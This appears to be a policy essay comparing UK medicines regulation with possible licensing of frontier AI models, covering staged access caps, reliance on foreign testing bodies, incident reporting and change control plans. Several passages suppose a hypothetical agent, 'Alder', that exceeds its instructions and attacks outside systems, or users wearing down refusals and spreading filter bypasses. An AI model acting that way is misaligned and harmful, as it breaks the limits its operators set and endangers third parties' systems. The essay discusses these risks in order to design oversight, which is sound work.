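But OpenAI set the conditions for itself and can relax them when it likes. It doesn't have to give a regulator specific evidence by a set date, and its permission to sell doesn't expire if it fails to provide that evidence. A conditional licence could have required OpenAI to report, within a few weeks, how often Astra completed the supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation with its safety classifiers on. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, it would have had to stop offering the model as an agent until it reported the figure.

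### Emergency permission for an AI model

An AI law might need its own version of regulation 174. For example, criminals might be using a new kind of attack to shut down hospital computers, and a hypothetical unlicensed model, Alder, might be able to find the flaws they exploit. Ministers could then allow the developer to supply Alder to the NHS and a few security companies for 30 days to repair those systems. As with the vaccines, any other use would be illegal.

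The law would have to define the emergency narrowly. Otherwise, a government could claim that a foreign rival's progress in AI was an emergency and use the power to bypass the approval system. A confirmed or suspected attack on essential services would be a suitable trigger. A minister who wanted to extend the permission beyond 30 days should have to ask Parliament.

Alder's developer would probably ask for protection from lawsuits, as vaccine manufacturers did. The case for it is the same, since the state would be asking for a product before its testing was finished. But if Alder damaged the computers of a company unconnected to the emergency, this protection would leave that company to bear the loss. If the state takes away the right to sue, it should pay for such damage.

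### What evidence could wait

A conditional licence for a frontier model should follow the European rule for medicines, which allows only one part of the dossier, the evidence from patients, to be incomplete. For a model, that part should be the evidence that only real use can provide, such as how often an agent exceeds its instructions in an ordinary office, or how quickly the developer's staff notice a misused account.

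The developer should have to finish its capability evaluations and its protection against theft before anyone outside has access to the model, since both can be done by then. If it were allowed to postpone the evaluations, the regulator would not know which abilities to withhold.

A one-year licence would be too long. The leading model changes every few weeks, so most customers might have moved to a successor by the time a renewal was due. Three months would be more realistic. If the developer reports on time but the regulator is slow, the licence should continue on its existing terms, as it does under the European rules, but access should not be widened. If the developer is late, the licence should end.

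If the service closed when Alder's licence expired, a bank that uses Alder to check its software every night would suddenly lose that protection. The regulator might therefore hesitate to enforce the deadline, as drug regulators hesitate to withdraw a medicine. An expired licence could instead return Alder to its original group of vetted users, unless the missing evidence concerned a danger from those users too.

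Authorisation under exceptional circumstances would have a narrower use for AI. No one can ethically test whether an AI model would help a terrorist carry out a real biological attack, just as researchers can't ethically infect people with smallpox to test a treatment. But every developer could say this about its model, so that can't justify general release. This type of authorisation would suit a model that helps a few secure laboratories design vaccines. The regulator could license the model for those laboratories alone and review the conditions every year, without ever expecting to allow public release.

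### What would count as unmet need

The unmet-need test stops drug companies from using incomplete evidence to sell another version of a treatment patients already have. A general-purpose model has no single condition to treat. Nearly every new model is better than the last at something, so nearly all of them would qualify if a higher benchmark score counted as an unmet need.

A stricter test would require the developer to name a task, the people who need it done, and the harm that waiting would cause. The developer would also have to show either that no approved model can do the task satisfactorily or that its own model would be a major improvement. Alder might qualify if it could find serious flaws in hospital software that approved models had missed. It would not qualify by writing advertisements faster or by helping a British company keep up with its competitors.

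This definition would also limit who gets access. A need to repair hospital software justifies supplying Alder to the people who do the repairs, but not giving the same abilities to millions of subscribers, who would have to wait for the ordinary decision.

The first model approved could remove the need for a second. If Alder received a full licence, a rival with a similar model could no longer use the faster route, and Alder's developer would have the market to itself while the rival waited for approval. The regulator could reduce this advantage by treating dependence on a single supplier as a need in itself, at least for essential services.

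### How far to widen access at each stage

A cap on use limits the damage from a failure that testing missed. The regulator could set the cap from the 3/*n* upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean test tasks. If it is willing to accept an average of *L* failures during the next stage, even when the true rate is as high as that bound, the cap on the number of tasks is

cap = *L* × *n* / 3

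Suppose Alder has completed 3,000 realistic test tasks without attacking anything outside its instructions, and the regulator will accept up to 10 such attacks per stage because staff can contain each one quickly. The first cap is 10,000 tasks. If Alder completes those without an attack, the total is 13,000 and the next cap is about 43,000. A single attack during those 10,000 tasks would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n* and reduce the next cap to about 27,000.

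| Stage | Who may use Alder | Most agent tasks | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 weeks | 20 vetted security companies | 10,000 | Full records of every task, checked by the regulator |
| Next 12 weeks | Businesses whose identity the developer has verified | 43,000 | The same records, and a new attempt by government testers to break the filters |
| Next 12 weeks | Some public customers, without the ability to write attack code | 188,000 | A complete dossier for an ordinary licence |

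The cap would count only tasks in which Alder acts on other computer systems, because a popular service may answer far more questions in a day than the capped number. The developer would have a strong reason to produce its evidence on time, because it could not gain more customers until it did. Drug companies with conditional licences mostly lack that incentive.

By the same calculation, caps are useless when a failure could kill thousands of people. The regulator might accept an average of only 0.01 failures per stage in that case, so after 3,000 clean tests the cap would be 10 tasks. The developer has to remove or withhold the dangerous ability instead, because no practical amount of supervised use could show that the risk was small enough.

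Early stages also reveal more about accidents than about misuse. Twenty security companies that could lose their contracts will not try to trick Alder into helping with a crime, so their good record is weak evidence that the filters will work once the public can use Alder. A drug trial has a similar weakness when it leaves out the sickest patients. The second stage therefore needs new attacks on the filters by government testers, and the regulator should not treat months of use without incident as a substitute.

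Supervisors must also be able to step in before harm is done. Someone sitting beside a learner driver can do this, and a doctor can check an AI system's reading of a scan before treating the patient. But an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to read one. In the first stage, the vetted companies could keep Alder on an isolated network and require a named employee to approve any action that reached outside it.

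### Why conditions fail for downloadable weights

All these conditions rely on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that hosts its model can count tasks, withhold abilities and switch the model off when the licence expires, and the regulator can inspect the records to check whether the developer did so.

Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this. It also no longer sees what people use the model for, so it may never gather the evidence meant to justify a full licence. If the licence expired after three months, British companies could no longer lawfully offer Alder as a service, but every private copy would still work.

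A developer might propose, as a compromise, giving the weights only to vetted organisations that run the model on their own secure computers. A bank could reasonably want this, because it could then use Alder without sending its software to another company. Contracts and inspections could enforce the conditions for a while, but a single stolen copy would make them permanently unenforceable. Each organisation is another place from which a thief could take the model, so the regulator should keep the number small.

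A developer also cannot earn the right to publish a model simply by running it as a hosted service without trouble. Alder's good record would come from a version with safeguards that the published copies would lack. Before publication, the developer would need separate evidence from skilled testers who had removed those safeguards and fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks.

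## Relying on other countries' assessments

A regulator can also review a finished dossier faster if experts in another country have already assessed it. Drug companies usually apply first in the United States or the European Union, where they can sell far more than in Britain. So by the time the MHRA sees a new drug, a foreign agency may have spent a year assessing it. Under an approach called reliance, the MHRA uses that agency's assessment to shorten its own but still makes the final decision.

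### The International Recognition Procedure

Since 1 January 2024, companies have been able to use the International Recognition Procedure if a "reference regulator" has approved the same product. The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* lists as reference regulators the national regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, the European Medicines Agency, and the national agencies of EU member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Products count as the same if they have the same ingredients, in the same amounts and form, and come from the same group of companies or a licensee.

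The procedure has two routes, both measured in calendar days from the point when the MHRA has checked that the application is complete.

| | Recognition A | Recognition B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Normally up to 10 years |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for questions | None | Up to 60 days, starting at Day 70 |
| If a major objection remains | The application may move to Recognition B | The CHM advises, and the application moves to the 210-day national timetable |

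Recognition A is for applications that need few extra checks. Any one of 23 circumstances puts an application on the longer route. For example, the drug may be the first of its class, the foreign licence may be conditional, or the main trial may have had no comparison group. The company may also have newer trial results than the foreign regulator saw, or want to use a factory that the regulator never assessed.

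Suppose a company with a first-in-class drug met the submission deadline of 14 May 2026. The clock started on 28 May, the CHM could discuss the drug on 31 July, and Day 70 fell on 6 August. The 110 days ended on 15 September if the MHRA had no questions, or on 14 November if the company took the full 60 days to answer questions.

A supplement to the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires the company to submit the foreign regulator's whole assessment in English, with only personal information redacted. For an American approval, this includes the FDA's medical, chemical and statistical reviews, its questions to the company and the company's answers, so British assessors can see what concerned the FDA. The FDA has no duty to send these documents, so the company must obtain them. The MHRA does not start its assessment if a report is missing.

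The company must also disclose whether any other reference regulator has refused the drug or taken it off the market, and explain why. It can't use an emergency approval, or one that was itself based on another regulator's work. Without that last rule, three countries could approve a drug based on a single review, and a fourth might mistake their approvals for three independent reviews.

The MHRA can reject an application if it finds the evidence too weak, even if every other regulator on the list has approved the drug. The usual British requirements still apply, and the company has the usual rights of appeal. The licence the MHRA grants is legally separate from the foreign one.

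### Assessing a drug together

Under the recognition procedure, a company cannot apply in Britain until it has a foreign regulator's decision, so Britain always decides later. Two other arrangements let regulators work on a drug at the same time.

The Access Consortium consists of the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. A company sends the same dossier to two or more of them, and those agencies divide up the work. One might assess the manufacturing evidence while another assesses the clinical trials, and they comment on each other's reports. The company gets one joint list of questions. The assessment takes 180 days, not counting the time the company spends on its answers. Each country then makes its own decision, so Canada could approve a drug that Switzerland refuses.

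Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, covers cancer medicines. The FDA coordinates the reviews and discusses the evidence with its partners, which include the MHRA. The project's first joint decisions came in September 2019, when the United States, Australia and Canada approved a two-drug combination for advanced cancer of the womb lining on the same day. Some companies apply to a partner country later, and that country's assessors may then work mainly from the FDA's finished review.

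The Access countries share the work more equally than the partners in Project Orbis do. Orbis partners benefit from the FDA's size and get earlier applications from companies that might otherwise have applied to smaller countries last, but they also depend more on the FDA's staff and priorities.

### What foreign AI bodies produce

An AI regulator could not copy the recognition procedure today, because no foreign body that examines frontier models licenses them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, comes closest to testing models the way AISI does. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and it can test in classified facilities.

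All the major American developers voluntarily let the US government test their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on the results. It also reports that CAISI had only a marginal role in the White House's decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline.

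President Trump's June executive order added a classified process for assessing AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. Developers who take part then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services. This gives officials time to examine a model and prepare, but the order does not let them approve or refuse it.

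The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a report on each model's safety. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But developers do not need the office's permission to release a model, so a model may be on sale in the EU only because officials have not yet acted against it.

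A network of government AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada, develops methods for evaluating AI models. Its members have jointly tested whether different teams get the same results from the same model, including in different languages and with AI agents. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would use the network's July meeting to publish advice on evaluating models, according to Reuters. This work could eventually help countries trust each other's results, but the network does not decide whether a model is fit for release.

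| Body | What it produces | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI) | Test results and advice to developers | No |
| NSA, under the June order | A classified decision that a model exceeds a cyber threshold | No |
| EU AI Office | Supervision, requests for information and its own tests | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but release needs no permission |
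| Network of AI institutes | Shared methods and joint tests | No |

### Using foreign test results in a British decision

A British regulator could still use foreign tests as evidence. The time saved would depend on four things that medicines regulators mostly take for granted.

American, European and British assessors apply similar legal tests of whether a drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. American and British patients also respond to drugs in broadly similar ways, so British assessors can usually learn most of what they need to know from an American trial. The results of an AI cyber test may transfer just as well, because a model that can break into a network in America can probably break into a similar one in Britain.

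Another country's decision to allow a model's release may not be right for Britain, even if Britain accepts the test results behind it. Suppose American officials give American power companies early access to a model so that the companies can find and repair flaws in their software. The officials may then reasonably conclude that a wider release would do little damage in the United States. But British power companies without early access would still have the flaws. A British regulator could therefore accept the American measurement of the model's abilities, but would need its own assessment of the danger to Britain.

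AI developers have no equivalent of the shared five-module dossier used for medicines. They publish "system cards" describing their models, but they choose the contents themselves. Two developers may report the same ability using different tests, amounts of computing power and definitions of success. The reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office under its code could become a shared format, and a British law could sensibly accept them as part of a dossier.

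A developer can prove that American and British testers had identical weights by comparing digital fingerprints, but it is harder to show that they tested the same service. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards to a small group of approved organisations, so a test of that version would reveal little about how well the filters on a public version worked. Capability results from a model without safeguards are therefore easier to reuse than safeguard results. The MHRA accepts two-year-old assessments of medicines, but an AI regulator could not do the same because safeguard results go out of date quickly.

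Medicines regulators have exchanged staff, inspection reports and confidential data for decades. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have an agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer, but CAISI has been unstable. The White House removed its new director after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

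The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring it more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

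These problems do not make the measurements wrong, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But a British assessor would need to see the full record of a test to know whether anyone had left out an awkward result. The MHRA gets the equivalent record from the drug company, but an AI developer could not lawfully hand over a classified American report. The American government could send the report to British officials with security clearance, but it could stop doing so. A British regulator that relied on the report also could not publish the main reason for its decision.

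The EU route is more promising in theory. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU once both sides have signed an agreement to protect it. AISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator, so a British licensing body would be better placed to request this information.

Developers may also object. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a report in October 2026 on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Liam Byrne's Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic refused, saying the redacted parts could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026) replied in his letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this was a reason not to publish those parts, but that the committee could still read them in confidence. He gave the company until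 11 December.

Anthropic's worry about its rivals is reasonable. Drug companies have the same worry, and the MHRA deals with it by keeping trade secrets confidential. But a drug company that withholds a foreign report from the MHRA cannot use the faster route, whereas Anthropic had no application at stake. An AI licensing law should likewise offer the shorter timetable only to developers who hand over foreign assessments in full.

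### The 2026 dispute over access

AISI had a more basic problem in 2026 than missing reports, because for some models it had nothing to test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had also tested Fable before release. But by then the American export controls had cut off British customers from both models, even though AISI had helped to check them.

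On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, discussed the decision in a letter to Byrne that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. His letter therefore described losing access to one model and did not mention a general ban.

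On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with allies, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

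A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

The request may not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request, but Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has published the date of the request. If the policy covered every new model, either American officials had finished with Astra before AISI received it, or the White House applied the policy unevenly.

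On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said several weeks of talks with the US government and developers, some of them at a meeting hosted by the King in Scotland, had helped to "retain access". Infosecurity Magazine stated as fact that the Trump administration had earlier blocked testers outside the United States. The more cautious Reuters account, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

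Narayan named only one of the models, which came from Google, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement is good evidence that AISI was testing new American models again, but it does not show that AISI had received the ones in dispute.

### Depending on a foreign government

The MHRA chooses to rely on the FDA. If the FDA's reviews became less thorough, the MHRA could remove the FDA from the list of regulators it relies on and assess each dossier itself in 210 days. British patients would wait longer, but drugs would still be properly assessed, because the company that wants to sell a drug can send its evidence to the MHRA without asking the American government.

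AISI has no such fallback, because the White House can pressure the developers that give it models. Narayan acknowledged this on 12 October, when he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. Two months earlier, he had described Britain's access as almost unique.

A licensing law would give Britain some bargaining power, because a developer would lose its British customers until it provided the model. This would probably persuade a reluctant company, but it would not help if the US government forbade the company to share the model. The company would obey American law, and Britain would get neither the product nor the test results.

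That would be worse than missing out on a drug, because criminals abroad could still use the model to attack British networks, and British defenders would not know what to expect.

Britain could give the American government less reason to object by running its tests on the developer's computers in the United States, so the weights would not leave the country. The White House would still have to agree to let the testers in. A treaty could require access within a fixed number of days after the American review starts. This would be more reliable than an informal promise, although a president could still break the treaty or withdraw from it.

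### Whether developers would skip Britain

Britain accounts for only about 3 per cent of world spending on medicines, so a company may reasonably apply there last. Researchers at Imperial College London counted 35 new medicines approved in the UK in 2021, compared with 40 in the EU and 52 in the United States. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, looked at drugs approved in the year to December 2023. Britain had approved four of them before the EU and 56 after it, and had not approved another eight by March 2024.

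These figures do not show how much of the gap was due to Britain's size. Companies also consider the price the NHS will pay, and in 2023 the MHRA had a backlog that it had caused itself. But during those years Britain could already rely on EU decisions, through a procedure that the International Recognition Procedure later replaced. Reliance made it easier to apply in Britain, but it did not make British approvals early, because the MHRA could use it only after European experts had given their opinion.

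AI developers sometimes delay launches in particular countries even where no law requires approval. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. OpenAI launched its Sora video generator in December 2024 but did not offer it in Britain or the EU until the end of February 2025. Both products eventually launched in the markets where they had been delayed, which suggests that large developers are more likely to postpone a launch in a rich market than to give it up.

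An approval rule could change that calculation for some models. If a model would earn a profit of *π* a week in Britain and stay competitive for *L* weeks, a developer that waits *T* weeks and spends *C* on its application gains from applying only when

*π* × (*L* − *T*) > *C*

Suppose a model called Alder would earn £1 million a week in Britain and stay competitive for 40 weeks. If a full application took 26 weeks and cost £15 million, Alder would earn only £14 million in the remaining 14 weeks, less than the cost of applying, so the developer would not apply. If the regulator could rely on a foreign assessment, the application might take 8 weeks and cost £5 million. Alder would then earn £32 million, and applying would be worthwhile. For a more popular model that earned £5 million a week, even the full application would be worthwhile.

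These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning suggests that the best-known models would probably arrive in Britain late, while specialist models and those from small developers might never come. A developer that already had an older model approved in Britain would also have less reason to submit a new one, since it should count only the profit the new model would add.

Relying on foreign approvals could reduce this risk a lot, but none of the foreign bodies currently issues any. Even if they did, the MHRA's timetable would be too slow to copy, because a leading model would often be overtaken before even the 60-day route ended. If an AI law used similar criteria, nearly every frontier model would also have to take the slower 110-day route, because each one has some ability that earlier models lacked. An AI regulator with a full foreign assessment should aim to decide in two or three weeks.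 It could use that time to run a few core tests of its own, check that the British service was the same product that was assessed abroad, and examine the risks particular to Britain.

Work-sharing like the Access Consortium's suits AI better, because the countries would test a model at the same time and could offer developers a larger combined market. Other governments have reasons to join. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* argues that they do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. Reuters reported in April that Kendall wanted to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham was opening up AISI's expertise to other countries.

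France and Germany would have to fit any joint assessment around the EU's AI Act, so Canada, Australia and Japan might be easier first partners. AISI could test a model's cyber capabilities while another institute tested it in other languages, and the developer would answer one list of questions. Each government would still decide for itself. The partners would have to agree in advance how to protect the model's weights and who could see the results, because if one of them leaked a model, the developer might refuse to work with any of them.

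## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing an approval

A medicines regulator approves a product on evidence from a few thousand people at most, or tens of thousands for a vaccine. Some harms appear only when millions take the product. The law therefore requires the company and the MHRA to keep monitoring a medicine after approval, and lets the licensing authority change or withdraw the licence.

### What the company must do after approval

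A company's application includes a risk management plan. The plan lists the drug's known and suspected harms and the gaps in the evidence, such as whether it is safe in pregnancy, and explains what the company will do about each. Warnings in the leaflet are often enough, but some plans restrict supply. For example, doctors now prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under a programme that requires pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant.

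Under the Human Medicines Regulations, the company must have a qualified person in charge of drug safety. It must report suspected serious reactions within 15 days and other reactions in the UK within 90 days. It must also reassess the balance of benefits and risks in reports to the MHRA, normally every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two and every three years after that.

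### The Yellow Card scheme

Dunlop's committee started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, by asking doctors to post it a yellow card when they suspected a drug had harmed a patient. Nurses, pharmacists and patients can now report too, mostly online. They only need to suspect a link, and MHRA staff investigate whether the drug was the cause.

Companies have to report, but for doctors and patients the scheme is voluntary. The MHRA has estimated that it hears about roughly 10 per cent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 per cent of the rest. Reports alone therefore can't show how often a drug causes a reaction. Assessors look instead for reactions that people report unusually often with one drug. British drug safety scientists published a simple measure of this in 2001, the proportional reporting ratio:

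PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction and *b* is the number that don't, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 400 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is 2 per cent divided by 0.4 per cent, or 5. A ratio that high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing.

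### AstraZeneca's vaccine and blood clots

When the MHRA authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine in December 2020, the trial safety data covered about 12,000 people who had received at least one dose. By March 2021 doctors in several European countries had reported that a few recently vaccinated people had developed blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Low platelets usually cause bleeding, so the combination stood out even in a handful of patients.

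British doctors reported similar cases through the Yellow Card scheme, and the MHRA published running totals.

| MHRA count | Reported cases | Doses given | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 March 2021 | 5 | 11 million | 0.5 |
| To 24 March | 30 | 18.1 million | 1.7 |
| To 31 March | 79 | 20.2 million | 3.9 |
| To 28 April (first or unknown doses) | 236 | 22.6 million | 10.4 |

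The reported rate rose about twentyfold in six weeks, although the vaccine had not changed. The first figure greatly understated the risk because it included only clots in the brain and the illness took days or weeks to develop. Publicity also helped doctors recognise it and led them to report patients they had already treated.

At the April rate, the trials would have produced an average of only 0.12 cases among 12,000 vaccinated people, so the chance of seeing even one was about 12 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial would have needed nearly 290,000 vaccinated volunteers to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, and a single case would hardly have proved that the vaccine caused it. In March 2021 the monitors of AstraZeneca's American trial searched for brain clots among 21,583 vaccinated volunteers and found none. This was little reassurance, because a trial of that size would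 usually find none even if the vaccine caused clots at the rate seen in Britain.

By 31 March, 19 of the 79 British patients had died. On 7 April the MHRA said the evidence of a link was getting stronger but the benefits still outweighed the risks for most people. It set no age limit. The same day the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises ministers on who should receive which vaccine, advised offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine where possible. By 28 April there had been 242 cases, including those after second doses, and 49 deaths. On 7 May the committee extended its advice to healthy adults under 40, if another vaccine was available and the change caused no substantial delay.

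The advice depended on age because younger people faced a higher risk from the clots and a lower risk from COVID-19. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre compared the two risks over 16 weeks at a low rate of infection. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, they estimated that the vaccine would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care and cause 1.1 cases of serious harm from clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 cases of harm.

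British officials therefore restricted the vaccine's use without withdrawing it. They could do so because the patients went to hospital, their records showed which vaccine they had received, and the NHS knew how many doses it had given. An AI regulator would at first have no comparable information about who had been harmed, which model was involved or how much it had been used.

### A reporting scheme for AI models

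An AI law could require each developer to file a monitoring plan and name a person responsible for it. The 15-day deadline used for medicines would be too long for some incidents, because instructions for bypassing a model's filters can spread online within hours. The law could instead give developers 24 hours to send a first warning of a serious incident and 15 days to explain what happened.

The regulator would also need a public reporting scheme for customers, security researchers, developers' own employees and people who think a model has harmed them. The scheme should accept reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried to enter another company's network and failed. The developer would have to record which version handled each task, as clinics record vaccine batches. It would also have to tell the regulator how many tasks each version had performed, so that the regulator could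 judge whether the number of incidents was high for that amount of use.

People must also know that the scheme exists. Many clinicians don't realise that the Yellow Card scheme already covers medical devices that use AI, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises evidence given to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, quotes the Commission as finding support for a national system for reporting AI incidents.

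The number of reports a regulator can expect is

*R* = *N* × *f* × *r*

where *N* is the number of uses, *f* is the share that cause harm and *r* is the chance that someone notices the harm and reports it. Suppose the imaginary model Alder performs a million tasks a week and attacks a system outside its instructions once in every 100,000. A test of 3,000 tasks would have only a 3 per cent chance of catching this. In use, Alder would make ten such attacks a week, and if people reported one in ten, the regulator would hear of the problem within about a week.

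But if a criminal uses Alder to plan a fraud or look for a way into a bank, *r* is close to zero. The criminal got what they wanted and won't report it. The victim may never discover the crime, and a victim who does will seldom know that a model was involved. The reporting scheme may receive no reports however often this happens, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

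A regulator would have to look for this kind of misuse. It could require developers to search their records for suspicious patterns of use, and could itself check a sample of those searches. Its own testers could also pose as criminals to see whether developers notice. The police and the National Cyber Security Centre could pass on evidence from attacks they investigate. Searching people's conversations intrudes on their privacy, so the law would need to limit who may read them and for what purpose. None of these methods would reveal what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer.

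### Which changes to a medicine need approval

A company changes a medicine many times after it goes on sale. It may move production to another factory or discover a new side effect. The Regulations call each change to the terms of the licence a variation, and sort variations by how much they could affect patients.

| Class | Example | When the company may make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Type IA | A new address for the company | At once, though it must notify the MHRA immediately or within 12 months |
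| Type IB | A new name for the medicine | After notifying the MHRA, if the agency does not object within 30 days |
| Type II | A new indication | After the MHRA approves it, with a standard assessment of 60 or 90 days |
| Extension | An injection that contains the same drug as a licensed tablet | After a new application |

The MHRA's silence can count as consent for minor changes, but never for a new drug. The agency also lets companies certify some changes themselves. *MHRA Self-Certification Guidance* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that this covers administrative and formatting updates but excludes all safety warnings and dose changes.

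When a company discovers a danger, it can use an urgent safety restriction. It tells the MHRA that it intends to add a warning or limit the drug's use, and can go ahead if the agency does not object within 24 hours. It then has 15 days to apply for the formal variation.

### Which changes to a model would need approval

An AI regulator could sort changes in a similar way, starting from what each change is likely to do to the risk.

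| Change | Usual class | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch that tightens a filter | Notify | Waiting for approval would leave the public exposed to a known flaw | Approve first if the developer retrains the model to fix the flaw |
| New tool | Approve first | A model that could only describe an attack might now carry it out | Notify if the tool cannot affect other systems, such as a calculator |
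| Longer context (the amount of text the model can consider at once) | Approve first | An agent may manage longer attacks, and a user has more room to wear down its refusals | Notify if the increase is within a limit the regulator has already tested |
| Further training | Approve first | The weights change, so old test results may no longer hold | New application if the model gains a dangerous ability |
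| Removed filter | New application | The original approval relied on the filter | Notify if the filter had nothing to do with the dangers assessed, such as one that blocks swearing |

For a safety patch, the developer should notify the regulator the same day and send test results soon afterwards, because a rushed fix can introduce another flaw. The developer should not have to publish details of the original flaw before customers have the new version.

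If all other updates needed separate decisions, the regulator would soon have a backlog, and developers might put off useful improvements. Device regulators have a possible solution, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for a defined set of future changes. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, the FDA already uses this approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has also agreed principles for adopting it.

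### How a change control plan works

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), such a plan should set out which changes the manufacturer may make and when, what evidence it needs before and after each change, and what results count as a pass. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will track versions, return to an earlier one and monitor the product in use.

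The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA and companies try out rules on real AI medical products. One of these products, NHS England's Safe Summarisation, drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its plan for changes covered its instructions, reference data, monitoring and underlying general-purpose model. Staff continuously measured how often the tool invented facts or left things out, and a proposed change could go ahead only if it met limits on the same measures.

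Suppose Alder's developer wants to retrain it every month on newly disclosed software flaws. When the regulator licensed Alder, the model could complete 7 of the 10 stages of a simulated cyber attack. The plan might allow a monthly update without a new decision if:

- the training data come only from sources named in the plan;
- the updated model completes no more than 8 stages;
- government testers' standard attacks on the filters succeed no more often than before;
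- the developer can restore the previous version within an hour.

The January update completes 8 stages and passes the other tests, so the developer releases it and notifies the regulator. The February update completes 9, only one more than January's but over the limit, so the developer must apply for approval. If the plan had compared each version only with the one before, Alder could have reached all 10 stages by March without the regulator making a decision.

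### What the AI Airlock found

The second phase of the Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, which the MHRA chose from 51 applications. Its findings suggest that a change control plan is useful for limited updates but hard to write well.

The main difficulty is that the type of technical change doesn't determine how much it matters. One change discussed for DeepX AI, which helps to assess skin lesions for cancer, was removing the step in which a clinician confirms its result. This might greatly alter the risk to patients without changing the model. For Safe Summarisation, replacing the underlying model could be a major or a minor change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way. A table like the one above is therefore only a starting point, and an AI regulator would need the power to move a change into a stricter class.

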